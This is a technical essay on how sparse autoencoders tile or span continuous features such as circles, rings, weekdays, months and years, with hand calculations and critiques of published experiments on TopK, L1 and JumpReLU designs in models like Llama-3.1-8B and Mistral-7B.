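The circle calculations in this section are again done by hand, assuming n evenly spaced directions and the best possible activations. If two latents can be active, three directions are again enough to reconstruct every point exactly, though a one-layer encoder needs four. The loss is then zero, so a finer tiling cannot lower it.

If only one latent can be active, the reconstruction must lie on a single direction, and the nearest one is best. For a point at an angle φ from that direction, the best activation is r cos φ, which leaves a squared error of r² sin² φ. Since φ is at most π/n, the mean squared error over the circle is

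r² (1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)).

| Number of directions | Mean squared error, one active latent | Mean squared error, two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293r² | 0 |
| 4 | 0.182r² | 0 |
| 8 | 0.050r² | 0 |
| 24 | 0.006r² | 0 |

Each further doubling of n cuts the error to about a quarter. This gives a much stronger incentive to add directions than the L1 penalty does. On a circle of radius 1, going from four directions to 24 lowers half the squared error by 0.088, about four times the reduction in the L1 loss at λ = 0.1.

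A one-layer encoder can achieve these errors. If each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, the latent with the nearest direction has the largest activation, which is exactly r cos φ. This works at any radius, because TopK ranks the activations instead of comparing them with a fixed threshold.

With two active latents, the same kind of encoder reconstructs points less accurately from a fine tiling than from four latents. As a point moves from one direction to the next, activation should shift from the first direction's latent to the second's, but a one-layer encoder keeps the two activations almost equal. With 24 directions and suitably scaled weights, the mean squared error is about 0.0055r², compared with zero for four latents.

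### A price for each active latent

Researchers usually train JumpReLU autoencoders, which give each latent its own threshold, with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of a fixed cap. This penalty favours tiling even when two latents could reconstruct the circle perfectly, because with extra directions, more points can each be reconstructed well enough by a single latent.

Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 0.05r² for each active latent. With four directions, points within 13 degrees of a direction have a lower loss with one latent, and all other points have a lower loss with two. The average loss is 0.090r², with 1.7 latents active on average. With 14 or more directions, every point has a lower loss with one latent, and with 24 the average loss is 0.056r². A penalty on the number of active latents can therefore lead to shattering in the strict sense, whereas an L1 penalty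 leaves most points with two active latents.

TopK can produce a similar effect indirectly, because all the features present in an input share the same k active latents. Suppose an input contains two circles of radius r in perpendicular planes, and k = 3. Two active latents are enough for either circle alone, but the pair spans four dimensions, so one circle is left with a single active latent. Tiling then reduces the mean squared error, which falls from 0.095r² with four latents per circle to 0.003r² with 24.

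BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, caps the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. Using fewer on one input leaves more for the rest, which can improve their reconstruction.

### How many directions a small budget requires

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi generalise the circle calculation to features with d dimensions. They ask how many directions N a dictionary needs if every point of a feature, at distance r from the origin, has to lie within ε of the span of at most k of them. If k is smaller than d, then for small enough ε

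N ≥ C (r/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where C depends on d, k and the shape of the feature but not on ε. If k is at least d, a basis of d directions reconstructs the feature exactly. (These counts allow negative activations.)

The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any k directions span a subspace with at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band whose area is at most proportional to (ε/r)^(d−k). A dictionary of N directions contains at most kN^k sets of up to k directions, and their bands together must cover the feature. So N^k must be at least proportional to (r/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

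How quickly the bound grows depends strongly on k. For a 16-dimensional feature, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 32,768 when k = 1, by 8 when k = 4, by 2 when k = 8, and by 1.05 when k = 15. A budget slightly below d therefore need not lead to many directions.

The bound also requires the feature to include every direction in its subspace within some angle of a central direction. A circle in a plane meets this condition, but a curve that winds through three or more dimensions does not. With k = 1, the number of directions needed for such a curve grows only in proportion to r/ε, regardless of d. Many of the proposed continuous features in language models, such as age or calendar year, are curves of this kind.

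Dalili and Mahdavi compared the k = 1 bound with a time-related feature in GPT-2. They took the feature's reconstructions from an existing SAE and approximated each one with the best single decoder direction out of N. Ten dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variance in these reconstructions, and for d = 10 the bound implies that doubling N lowers the worst error by only about 7 per cent. The worst error did fall slowly, but they fitted the height of the predicted line to the data, so the comparison tests only the line's slope.

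They also extend the bound to inputs that contain noise and other features, which adds terms to ε for the noise and the overlap between features. This version still requires the k for the whole input to be smaller than the dimension of the one feature, so it doesn't cover the two circles with k = 3, or any other budget that is large enough for each feature alone but too small for all of them together.

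### Halving the budget from 64 to 32

In one experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi tested a shared limit of this kind. They created 256 artificial features, each with 1 to 16 dimensions, in a 768-dimensional space, and made each training vector by adding four of them and a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents and k set to 64 or 32. For each feature, they projected the latents' contributions onto its subspace and counted how many latents made up 90 per cent of the total squared length.

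| Feature dimension d | Latents, k = 64 | Latents, k = 32 | Variance explained, k = 64 | Variance explained, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

With k = 64, the counts are close to 2d, which would be one latent for each half-axis. Four 16-dimensional features have 64 dimensions in total, so k = 64 always allowed one active latent per dimension. At least in this experiment, TopK appears to have spanned the features when k was large enough.

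With k = 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose about twentyfold, while the other counts stayed the same or fell slightly. This is probably because TopK discards the smallest activations first. All features had the same average squared length, so a typical coordinate of a 16-dimensional feature is half as large as one of a 4-dimensional feature.

The figure of 646.8 seems to include hundreds of latents for other features that overlap slightly with the subspace, so it probably isn't evidence of very fine tiling. A dictionary of 4,096 latents could give that many latents of their own to only six features. Unless very few of the 256 features had 16 dimensions, most of these latents must also have served other features. The variance explained within the subspace also fell by half, which suggests that the autoencoder largely stopped representing the 16-dimensional features.

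This outcome is consistent with the covering bound, which gives the number of directions needed for accurate reconstruction but does not require training to reconstruct every feature accurately. When the budget is too small, the autoencoder can tile a feature or reconstruct it badly, and here it mostly reconstructed features badly.

### A sweep over k

Bhalla and colleagues varied k over a wider range, using features with fewer dimensions. Their benchmark contains 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled the shapes to equal average size, then trained nine TopK autoencoders, each with 512 latents and with k between 3 and 25, on two million sums of a few shapes. They evaluated the autoencoders on sums of four shapes.

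To measure capture, they chose about d decoder directions for each shape, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. They then kept only those latents' activations and calculated how much of the shape's variance the autoencoder still reconstructed. This score peaked near k = 4. They also counted the latents active on at least a tenth of each shape's points and measured how widely those points were spread. From these measurements they describe three regimes: shattering at low k, capture at intermediate k, and dilution at high k, where many redundant latents are active at each point.

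Goodfire's companion article places dilution between shattering and capture because it orders the three by how much their sets of active latents overlap. If they are ordered by k instead, dilution comes last.

The evidence for shattering is thin, because k = 3 is the only value tested below the peak. With four shapes present and three active latents, at least one shape has no active latent of its own. Bhalla and colleagues describe latents at low k as broadly shared among shapes, unlike the 24 specialised latents that each cover part of a circle.

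The location of the peak is also hard to interpret. The shapes have one to four dimensions, about 2.6 on average, so four of them need around 10.5 active latents for exact reconstruction. At k = 4, each shape gets only one active latent on average, which is too few to span most of them.

Part of the explanation may be that the score undercounts solutions with one latent for each half-axis. Four such latents reconstruct a circle perfectly, but the two that the score selects, for example right and up, reproduce only half of the variance. Allowing a third or fourth latent may not help, because the left and down latents add no new direction and so may not be selected. By the same measure, a coarse tiling by four latents with one active at a time scores 0.41, not much below the perfect solution's 0.5. In another analysis in the paper, based on which latents are active together, the groups were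 clearest at k of about 8 to 16, a range that includes 10.5.

#### Comparing the two experiments

Two studies found opposite effects of changing k, but they tested different ranges. Dalili and Mahdavi found more latents per feature when they lowered k, often to a value too small for the features present, while Bhalla and colleagues found more when they raised it far above what was necessary. TopK selects k latents even when fewer would be enough, so at k = 25 in the benchmark, more than half of the active latents have no dimension of their own to represent.

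A surplus of active latents does not seem to be enough for dilution. If the five dimensions in Dalili and Mahdavi's table were equally common, four features together had 33 dimensions on average, so k = 64 was also about twice what the average input needed. Yet the counts stayed near 2d. Dictionary size may explain the difference. Half-axis latents for all 256 features would take about 4,200 latents, slightly more than the 4,096 available, while the 48 shapes in the benchmark would take only about 250 of its 512. Dilution may therefore require spare latents in the dictionary as well as a surplus of active ones. Neither experiment varied dictionary size, so this remains a conjecture.

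### When many dictionaries have the same loss

No theorem shows that TopK training must fragment a feature. Dalili and Mahdavi state that their result on the L1 penalty does not extend to TopK, and their covering bound applies only to budgets smaller than d. When a feature always has enough active latents, a basis reaches the lowest possible loss, but so can many larger dictionaries. Since these solutions have the same loss, which one the autoencoder learns depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

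In practice, training can still produce tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with 256 latents on a circle, a sphere and a helix, with 5 per cent noise and four active latents per input. The latents specialised in local regions, much as they did in an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. A shortage of active latents cannot explain this, because none of the shapes has more than three dimensions and a small set of latents could have spanned each one.

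## Which part of the autoencoder does the carving: the penalty, the spare latents or the encoder?

When Michaud and colleagues let the radius of an artificial feature vary, they found that an L1 penalty and spare latents do not always produce tiling. Something other than the penalty must therefore matter, most likely the encoder, which determines where each latent is active.

### From a circle to a ring

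Michaud and colleagues trained each autoencoder to reconstruct a single feature. In one set of runs, they drew points from a sphere of radius 1 in spaces of several dimensions (in two dimensions, the sphere is a circle). In another set, they drew points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre; in two dimensions, these points form a broad ring. They trained autoencoders with increasing numbers of latents and recorded the final loss. Each run took 12,000 steps, with 2,048 points per step, and λ was 0.1 for the ReLU autoencoders.

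On the hollow shapes, adding latents could keep lowering the loss up to dozens of latents for the circle and at least 10,000 for the higher-dimensional spheres. When the radius varied, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents for a shape in d dimensions, which is four for the ring. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a basis with one latent for each half-axis, and they consider a varying radius more realistic.

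JumpReLU autoencoders gave the same pattern, but this is little evidence that the kind of penalty makes no difference, because the comparison changed the encoder and hardly changed the penalty. JumpReLU usually comes with a penalty on the number of active latents. Michaud and colleagues used a smooth substitute, which in its standard form is λ tanh(cf) for an activation f. It levels off when cf is large and then resembles a count. With their settings, λ = 1 and c = 0.1, the penalty is 0.197 for an activation of 2 and almost exactly 0.1f for smaller activations, which is nearly the same L1 penalty as before.

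The L1 penalty can't explain why the ring differs from the circle, because with optimal codes, extra directions reduce the penalty by the same percentage at every radius. The absolute reduction is larger on the ring because its points are farther from the centre on average (1.25 if all distances are equally likely, 1.4 if the points are spread evenly over its area). At λ = 0.1, using 24 directions instead of four for exact reconstruction reduces the penalty by 0.027 on the circle and by at least 0.033 on the ring.

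### A threshold suits only one radius

Michaud and colleagues do not propose a mechanism. The explanation below is an inference from the form of the encoder, and its figures are hand calculations.

A ReLU latent is active where w · x exceeds a threshold t. If w has length one and x lies at distance r and angle φ from it, the condition is

r cos φ > t.

Suppose t is 0.94. On a circle of radius 1, the latent is then active within 20 degrees of its direction. At radius 2, it is active within 62 degrees, and at radius 0.9, it is never active.

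The activations are also the wrong size. The table below is for many evenly spaced latents with equal thresholds, whose encoder weights are scaled so that points at radius 1 are reconstructed at the correct length.

| Arc on which each latent is active at radius 1 | Average L1 penalty at radius 1 | Reconstructed length at radius 0.9 | At radius 1.1 | At radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 1.27 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
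| 120° | 1.12 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| 80° | 1.05 | 0.46 | 1.61 | 8.0 |
| 40° | 1.01 | 0 | 4.1 | 48 |

Narrower arcs lower the L1 penalty but make the reconstruction much more sensitive to the radius. With 40-degree arcs, a point 10 per cent too far out has a reconstruction about four times as long as it should be.

Combining latents with different thresholds cannot cancel their errors. A latent that is zero when the feature is absent cannot have a negative threshold. If its threshold is positive, doubling a point's distance from the origin more than doubles the latent's activation. So if the encoder and decoder directions agree, a reconstruction that is correct at one radius is too long at twice that radius, unless all the thresholds are zero.

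With all thresholds at zero, extra directions no longer reduce the L1 penalty. Each latent is then active on half of the circle. If its encoder weights have length a, its average activation is ar/π, and on average it contributes at most ar²/4 to the product x · x̂. Exact reconstruction requires this product to equal r², so the lengths a must add up to at least 4, and the average penalty is at least

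4r/π ≈ 1.27r.

Four latents along the half-axes already reach this minimum. By the same argument, 2d latents along the half-axes give the lowest possible penalty in d dimensions for an encoder with zero thresholds. This matches where the loss levelled off.

A trained autoencoder only needs to reconstruct its inputs approximately, so small positive thresholds may still reduce the loss, but they don't produce narrow arcs. With t = 0.1, each latent is active within 78 degrees of its direction at radius 0.5 and within 87 degrees at radius 2. Even with very many latents, the L1 penalty per unit of reconstructed length would then be only 1 to 6 per cent lower than with four half-axis latents.

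The calculation also makes a flat loss curve weaker evidence for a basis. The earlier dilution example, with 24 latents and zero thresholds, reconstructs the ring exactly with an average L1 penalty of 1.27r, just as four latents do. The flat curve shows that latents beyond 2d are of little use, but they could be inactive or overlap heavily, and we could only distinguish these cases by looking at their activations.

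### Half-spaces and cones

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which regions different encoders can select. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a plane, the boundary is a straight line. A line can cut off an arc of any width from a circle, but it can't cut a narrow sector out of a thick ring if the sector includes points both near the centre and far from it.

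JumpReLU latents activate in the same regions as ReLU latents, but once w · x exceeds the threshold, they return the whole value instead of only the excess. This reduces the error in the reconstruction's length but doesn't remove it. If 40-degree arcs reconstruct points at radius 1 correctly, points at radius 2 have reconstructions of length 4.5, compared with 48 for ReLU. Points at radius 0.9 still activate no latents.

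TopK selects latents by rank alone, and their ranking does not change as x moves outwards along a ray from the encoder's offset. Hindupur and colleagues show that a TopK latent is active on a union of flat-sided cones with their tips at the offset. On the ring, such a cone covers the same range of angles at every radius. Radial variation should therefore not prevent a TopK autoencoder from tiling when k is too small to span the feature. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK, so this is a prediction. It probably does not extend to BatchTopK, because sharing the cap across a batch in effect applies one threshold to all its inputs.

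Hindupur and colleagues tested the effect of these regions on six clusters of points in a plane. The clusters lay 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the centre, and each autoencoder had 128 latents. They measured how well a latent picked out one cluster with the F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on every point of the cluster and no other point. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane containing an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. With equal-sized clusters, this limits the F1 score for an inner cluster to 0.67.

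The TopK latents scored similarly on both clusters, but not particularly well on either. Cones can separate all six clusters by angle, so training may not find suitable regions even when they are available.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose encoder uses distances instead of half-spaces or cones. Each latent has a reference point, and its activation depends on how close the input is to this point compared with the other latents' reference points. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. This shows that a different design can pick out regions that ReLU and JumpReLU miss, but it does not isolate the encoder's effect, because SpaDE also changes the penalty, weighting each activation by the squared distance to the reference point.

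The six-cluster experiment provides some evidence that TopK can span a feature when k is large. Hindupur and colleagues attribute the very low error of some TopK autoencoders to a solution in which two latents act as perpendicular axes for all the data. Two non-negative latents can do this with a shifted offset, which has no disadvantage here because the feature is never absent. The values of k ranged from 4 to 64, although the data had only two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi also used a large k when they trained TopK autoencoders on a circle, but those autoencoders tiled it. The results might differ because the radius varied in the six-cluster data but hardly at all on the circle. However, the theory gives no reason to expect this effect for TopK, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

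The shapes of the regions also appear to matter on real activations. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space of Llama-3.1-8B's weekday feature and coloured each point by its most active latent. The TopK autoencoder divided the space by angle, and the L1 autoencoder divided it with flat boundaries. The colours show only the strongest latent at each point, so they cannot show how far the active regions overlap.

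### Non-negative activations

Research on biological neurons offers an example of tiling with no L1 penalty. Neurons cannot have negative firing rates, and Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, asked what follows from that constraint. Their networks have no decoder and do not reconstruct the input. Instead, they assign each input x an output vector y so that similar inputs have similar outputs. In the simplest version, training minimises

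−Σ (x · x′ − α)(y · y′)

over all pairs of inputs, where α is a similarity threshold. The length of each output vector is limited and no entry may be negative.

For the original similarity-matching objective, which has no constraint on signs and no threshold, an optimal solution projects the data onto the directions with the most variance. On a circle, this amounts to spanning the plane. With the constraint and the threshold, Sengupta and colleagues derived the activity of each unit on a circle of radius 1 as

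A · ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ),

where φ is the unit's preferred angle and ψ is half the width of its arc. This is the same shape that a ReLU latent has on a circle. The units tile the circle with overlapping arcs, and numerical solutions with a finite number of units agreed closely with the formula. They obtained corresponding results for a sphere and for the set of rotations in three dimensions.

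Non-negativity alone does not make the arcs narrow. Solving the equation of Sengupta and colleagues by hand gives an arc of 40 degrees at a threshold of α = 0.93, 120 degrees at α = 0.45 and 180 degrees at α = 0. At α = 0, four units along the half-axes achieve the same value of the objective as any larger even number of evenly spaced units, so the constraint splits each axis into two halves but does not favor any finer division.

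The threshold adds a penalty of its own. Expanding the objective gives the term α Σ (y · y′), which equals α times the sum of each unit's squared total activity. For signed coordinates on a circle, positive and negative values cancel, so the term is zero. The threshold makes activities non-negative, so they cannot cancel, and a unit can reduce its penalty only by being less active. Although the objective has no L1 penalty on each input's activations, it therefore has a related penalty on each unit's activations across the whole dataset.

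Other networks in this family also tile. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports localised responses on rings, including one with unevenly distributed points.

*A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) trained a network of 100 units on 71 photographs of a shoe, each rotated 5 degrees further than the last, and individual units came to respond to particular ranges of rotation. Every photograph was scaled to the same length before training. The circle and the sphere that Sengupta and colleagues analysed also have a fixed radius. The rings in *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* add uneven sampling rather than varying strength.

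Non-negativity can also have the opposite effect and single out one basis. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes how to recover independent sources that are never negative and often close to zero. Rotating the whitened data so that all the coordinates are non-negative recovers the sources. A non-negative similarity-matching network can find this rotation, and the network then has one unit per source instead of many units per plane.

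Tiling doesn't require non-negative activations either. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an L1 penalty rewards extra directions even when activations can be negative. A latent that could take either sign would cover a pair of opposite arcs of the circle instead of one arc.

### Where spare directions go

Tiling needs more directions than a basis has, so ICA, which learns only a basis, cannot tile. But the extra directions in a larger dictionary can also serve other purposes. Research on sparse coding, which computes each input's code by optimisation instead of with a one-layer encoder, provides examples from images and sound.

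Sparse coding of natural images typically produces Gabor functions, which are small patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. Their position and orientation can vary continuously, so a larger dictionary could simply contain more finely spaced ones. Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found that new types of dictionary element appeared as the number of elements approached ten times the number of dimensions. At the same reconstruction accuracy, the more varied dictionaries had a lower L1 norm. Finer tiling would lower the norm too, so the lower norm alone does not show how much the new types contributed.

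*Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012) reports a similar result for spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Larger dictionaries contained more varied and complex elements, whether the method limited the number of active elements or minimised the L1 norm. Dictionary size therefore seems to have mattered more than the exact form of the sparsity objective.

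Michaud and colleagues trained each autoencoder on only one feature, so the latents had no other features to represent. Their results on hollow spheres therefore show how many latents a feature can take up without competition, which may be more than it would get in a real network.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Spare latents are necessary for tiling but not sufficient, since autoencoders on the ring had plenty and gained almost nothing from using them. An L1 penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient. TopK autoencoders tile without one, and on the ring the loss levelled off at 2d latents even with the penalty. Non-negativity is also neither necessary nor sufficient, although it doubles the number of latents in a basis and prevents activity from cancelling.

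The encoder must also be able to restrict each latent to a narrow range of angles at every radius in the data. A ReLU encoder can do this on a hollow circle but not on a broad ring. If this explanation is right, how finely an L1 autoencoder tiles a feature should depend on how much the feature's strength, or radius, varies. A feature with nearly constant strength could have many narrow tiles, but if the strength varies by a factor of four, as on the ring, each latent should be active on almost half of the circle.

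## What do autoencoders trained on real networks do with continuous features?

In the experiments on circles and rings, each autoencoder was trained on a single artificial feature whose subspace the researchers had chosen. In a real network, nobody knows the subspace beforehand, and the autoencoder must use the same latents to represent thousands of other features. Researchers therefore pick a property such as temperature, collect activation vectors in which it varies, and look for latents that respond to it. Bhalla and colleagues did this for nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that trained SAEs spread these concepts over more latents than their subspaces have dimensions, and that many of the latents overlap.

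### Nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B

For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues gave the model texts that varied the concept, such as "Today it's 72 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the layer 19 activation vector at the last token of each text.

| Concept | Number of texts | Arrangement of the vectors | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, given as a hex code | about 900 | curved bowl | "color" |
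| Temperature | 150 | line | "outside" |
| Age | 99 | line | full stop |
| Geographical coordinates | about 4,000 | branching tree | "of" |
| Day of the week | 420 | circle | the day |
| Calendar year | 199 | helix | end of the year |
| Formality | 1,000 | line | end of the text |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | line | end of the sentence |
| Political bias | varies | one-dimensional | end of the text |

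To check that the model uses these arrangements, they moved a vector in small steps from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. The model's predictions changed smoothly, including, for temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". This shows that the directions affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the feature is continuous. A network's output probabilities depend continuously on its activations, so small steps between any two vectors would also change these probabilities gradually.

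They then trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on activations from 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, with 64, 128 or 256 active per token, except in the L1 design, where they varied λ instead. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, as 16 of the 25 they list did. SpaDE, the design with a distance-based encoder, explained only about 62 per cent here.

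Among the three L1 autoencoders with 65,536 latents, the one with the largest λ reconstructs the activations best, explaining 96 per cent of the variance. This looks odd, because a larger penalty should make reconstruction worse. The comparison between designs is therefore less reliable than the results that all the designs share.

### Rebuilding a concept from a growing set of latents

The main test applies the capture score that Bhalla and colleagues had used on artificial shapes to larger and larger sets of selected latents. If an SAE spans a feature, the score should stop rising once the set contains enough latents to span the feature's subspace. On Llama, the score kept rising until the number of latents was well above the feature's dimension.

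Several things besides tiling could delay the plateau. The selection rule may again choose unrelated latents over the second latent of an opposite pair, so a solution with one latent for each half-axis could look more spread out than it is.

Real features also fit less neatly into a few dimensions than a circle does. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi applied principal component analysis (PCA) to activations from GPT-2. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they explain. It took 14 directions to explain 90 per cent of the variance across prompts with time-related words, and 33 for prompts with place names. These categories are broader than a single concept, and GPT-2 is a smaller model, but the results show that a picture in two or three dimensions can leave out much of the variation.

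Some of that variation may be unrelated to the concept. The 420 weekday texts have the form "It's {time} on {day}", with 60 texts per day if all days are equally common. A latent that responds to the time would help explain the variance in these vectors without representing the weekday.

Finally, if the encoder matters as much as the calculations on the ring suggest, TopK should be able to tile features of varying strength more finely than L1 or JumpReLU. The reported curve can't confirm or refute this because it is an average over concepts and SAE designs.

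### How individual latents respond

The responses of individual latents are more direct evidence. On a circle, a latent that acts as half of a coordinate axis is active over half the circle, while a tile is active over a shorter stretch. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each SAE's ten leading latents against the calendar year. In most SAEs, some latents responded to the final digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The activations rose and fell smoothly, and several latents covered each range of years.

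This arrangement needs fewer latents than a row of tiles along a line. Ten latents for the final digit and about twenty for the decade could tell 199 years apart, while a row with one tile per year would need 199 latents. The arrangement would also fit a helix that makes one turn per decade, because a final-digit latent would cover the same narrow sector of every turn and a decade latent would cover one turn.

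However, Llama's tokenizer offers a simpler explanation. It splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". The vector at the end of "The date is 1987" therefore belongs to the token "7", and the token before it identifies the decade. Latents that detect these two tokens would produce the same periodic and decade-long responses even if the model had no continuous representation of time. The smoothness of the curves counts against pure token detection, but the example is still poorly suited to distinguishing tiling from token detection.

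In every SAE design, different latents were strongest near different days in the weekday feature's space. For colour and sentence length, the SAEs reconstructed the curved arrangement in roughly straight pieces as they used more latents. Individual latents covered local parts of the range, but many had mixed responses that did not divide it cleanly.

### Why Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution

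In autoencoders trained on Llama, several latents respond at each value of a continuous feature, and the active set changes gradually with the value, whereas in pure shattering one latent would switch off as the next switched on. Bhalla and colleagues describe each active set as a redundant local basis that reconstructs only the nearby part of the feature.

They support this reading with statistics on which latents are active together. For each pair of latents, they estimated a coupling, which is positive if activity in one makes activity in the other more likely once the remaining latents are taken into account. For a group of latents G, they then averaged the signs of all the couplings:

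ρ(G) = (number of positive pairs − number of negative pairs) / (number of pairs).

In a captured feature, the same latents are active together for every value, so ρ is close to 1. In a shattered feature, the latents exclude one another, so ρ is close to −1. In dilution, neighbouring latents are active together and distant ones exclude one another, so ρ lies in between. Both forms of tiling also require a group with many more latents than the subspace has dimensions. The groups in the Llama SAEs had mixed signs.

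Couplings of mixed sign do not establish dilution on their own, as a hand calculation on the circle shows. Suppose the circle is usually absent and is represented by the four half-axis latents. Neighbouring latents, such as right and up, tend to be active together, but opposite latents, such as right and left, never are. Four of the six pairs are positive and two are negative, so ρ is 1/3, although these latents span the plane and reconstruct it perfectly. Only the size of the group distinguishes this solution from dilution. The case for dilution in Llama therefore depends more on the late plateau and the local, overlapping responses than on the couplings.

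Bhalla and colleagues suggest that an unsuitable sparsity budget causes the dilution, by analogy with their artificial shapes, where dilution appeared when k was high. The Llama experiments did not isolate this cause. Nobody knows how many features a typical token contains, so 64 active latents may be too many for one token and too few for another.

They also compared the SAEs with one another. Decoder directions matched poorly between SAEs, and so did activations on random text, but on vectors from a single concept, the activations of different SAEs formed very similar arrangements. We would expect this if each SAE tiled the feature but divided it at different places, since one tiling of a circle is as good as another. We would also expect it if the SAEs spanned the plane with different axes, and any SAE that reconstructs a concept well must preserve its shape. The comparison therefore shows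 that individual latents are not stable between SAEs, but not how each SAE represents the feature.

### Is one latent per day a mistake?

The clearest examples of tiling are also the easiest to dispute. An SAE with one latent per day of the week may have correctly described seven separate things, since there are only seven days and Gupta and colleagues found almost nothing in the arcs between them. On this view, it would be a mistake to treat the circle as one feature just because the seven points lie on it.

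The objection is weaker if the model computes with the whole circle, as the interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest. But a computation can use the positions of seven points without using anything between them. One latent per day would then identify each day correctly but would not show how the days are arranged, which the computation depends on.

How to interpret a selective latent depends on which token the vector came from. For weekdays and years, the last token is all or part of the value, so a latent that only detects a word or number would look selective. For temperature and age, the vector comes from a later token that is the same in every text, such as "outside", so the model must have carried the value forward, and word detection can't explain the latent's response. The inputs were still separate numbers, but there are natural values between them.

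The objection applies only partly to colour, because the roughly 900 hex codes cover many shades and the last token is always "color". At that token, however, the model is about to name a colour, and it has far fewer names than shades. A latent that responds to a range of reds might therefore represent the upcoming word "red" rather than a range of hues. If so, the responses should change abruptly where the colour name changes.

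Formality, political bias and sentence length are least affected by this problem, because no particular word stands for each value. The mixed responses to sentence length are therefore better evidence about continuous features than the tidy weekday regions, although long sentences also differ from short ones in content and grammar.

#### Position in a line and the angle of a curve

A similar quantity is the number of characters in the current line, which a model has to track when it writes text in lines of fixed width. The text never states this number. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines. They found that the model represents these counts along a curve, and that different latents respond to different, overlapping ranges of counts. Discrete words cannot account for this pattern,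 so it is one of the better cases of tiling in a language model.

The orientation of a curve in an image is another continuous variable. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons each respond to curves at one orientation. The SAEs contained curve detectors for orientations that fell in the gaps between those neurons. Since orientation has no natural boundaries, the discrete-values objection does not apply. But the network's neurons already tiled the range of orientations, so the SAEs may have copied that tiling instead of creating a new one.

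### Months in Mistral-7B

Months are as discrete as weekdays, but far more than twelve latents respond to them. Dalili and Mahdavi examined layer 8 of Mistral-7B with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had published. That SAE has 65,536 latents, about 285 of which are active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens. Dalili and Mahdavi first subtracted the average for each sentence from the vectors at month names, which left the twelve months arranged in a ring.

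They then selected every latent that was active on at least 20 per cent of the occurrences of some month name and on less than 1 per cent of other tokens. This gave 77 latents, more than six per month. For each point on the ring, they also identified the latent that contributed most in that point's direction. Twelve latents were the largest contributor at one or more points, and together they accounted for 28 per cent of the selected latents' total activation on month names.

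The remaining 65 latents therefore carried 72 per cent of the activation. The twelve leading latents carried an average of 2.3 per cent each, and the others 1.1 per cent each. The spread is more even than a small set of axes or one latent per month would produce. This fits dilution better than shattering. The objection that there are only twelve months cannot explain 77 latents.

The selection rule accepts latents that respond to June alone, to all summer months, or to every month, as well as latents that depend on context, such as one for months in publication dates. The 77 latents therefore may not divide up the ring. The share of activation measures how active a latent is, not how much it contributes to the ring.

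### Tiling and the splitting of broad concepts

Latents that depend on context would be an example of a different phenomenon, usually called feature splitting. When a dictionary grows, several latents for narrower concepts often replace one latent for a broad concept. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three more specific ones in a larger dictionary. The narrower concepts are categories that need not have any order or in-between values.

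Dalili and Mahdavi use "feature splitting" for both phenomena. By their definition, a feature splits whenever representing it takes more dictionary directions than may be active at once. This definition suits their theorems, but counting latents can't show which phenomenon produced them. For example, a single latent for animals might split into latents for dogs, cats and horses in a network with no continuous feature for animals.

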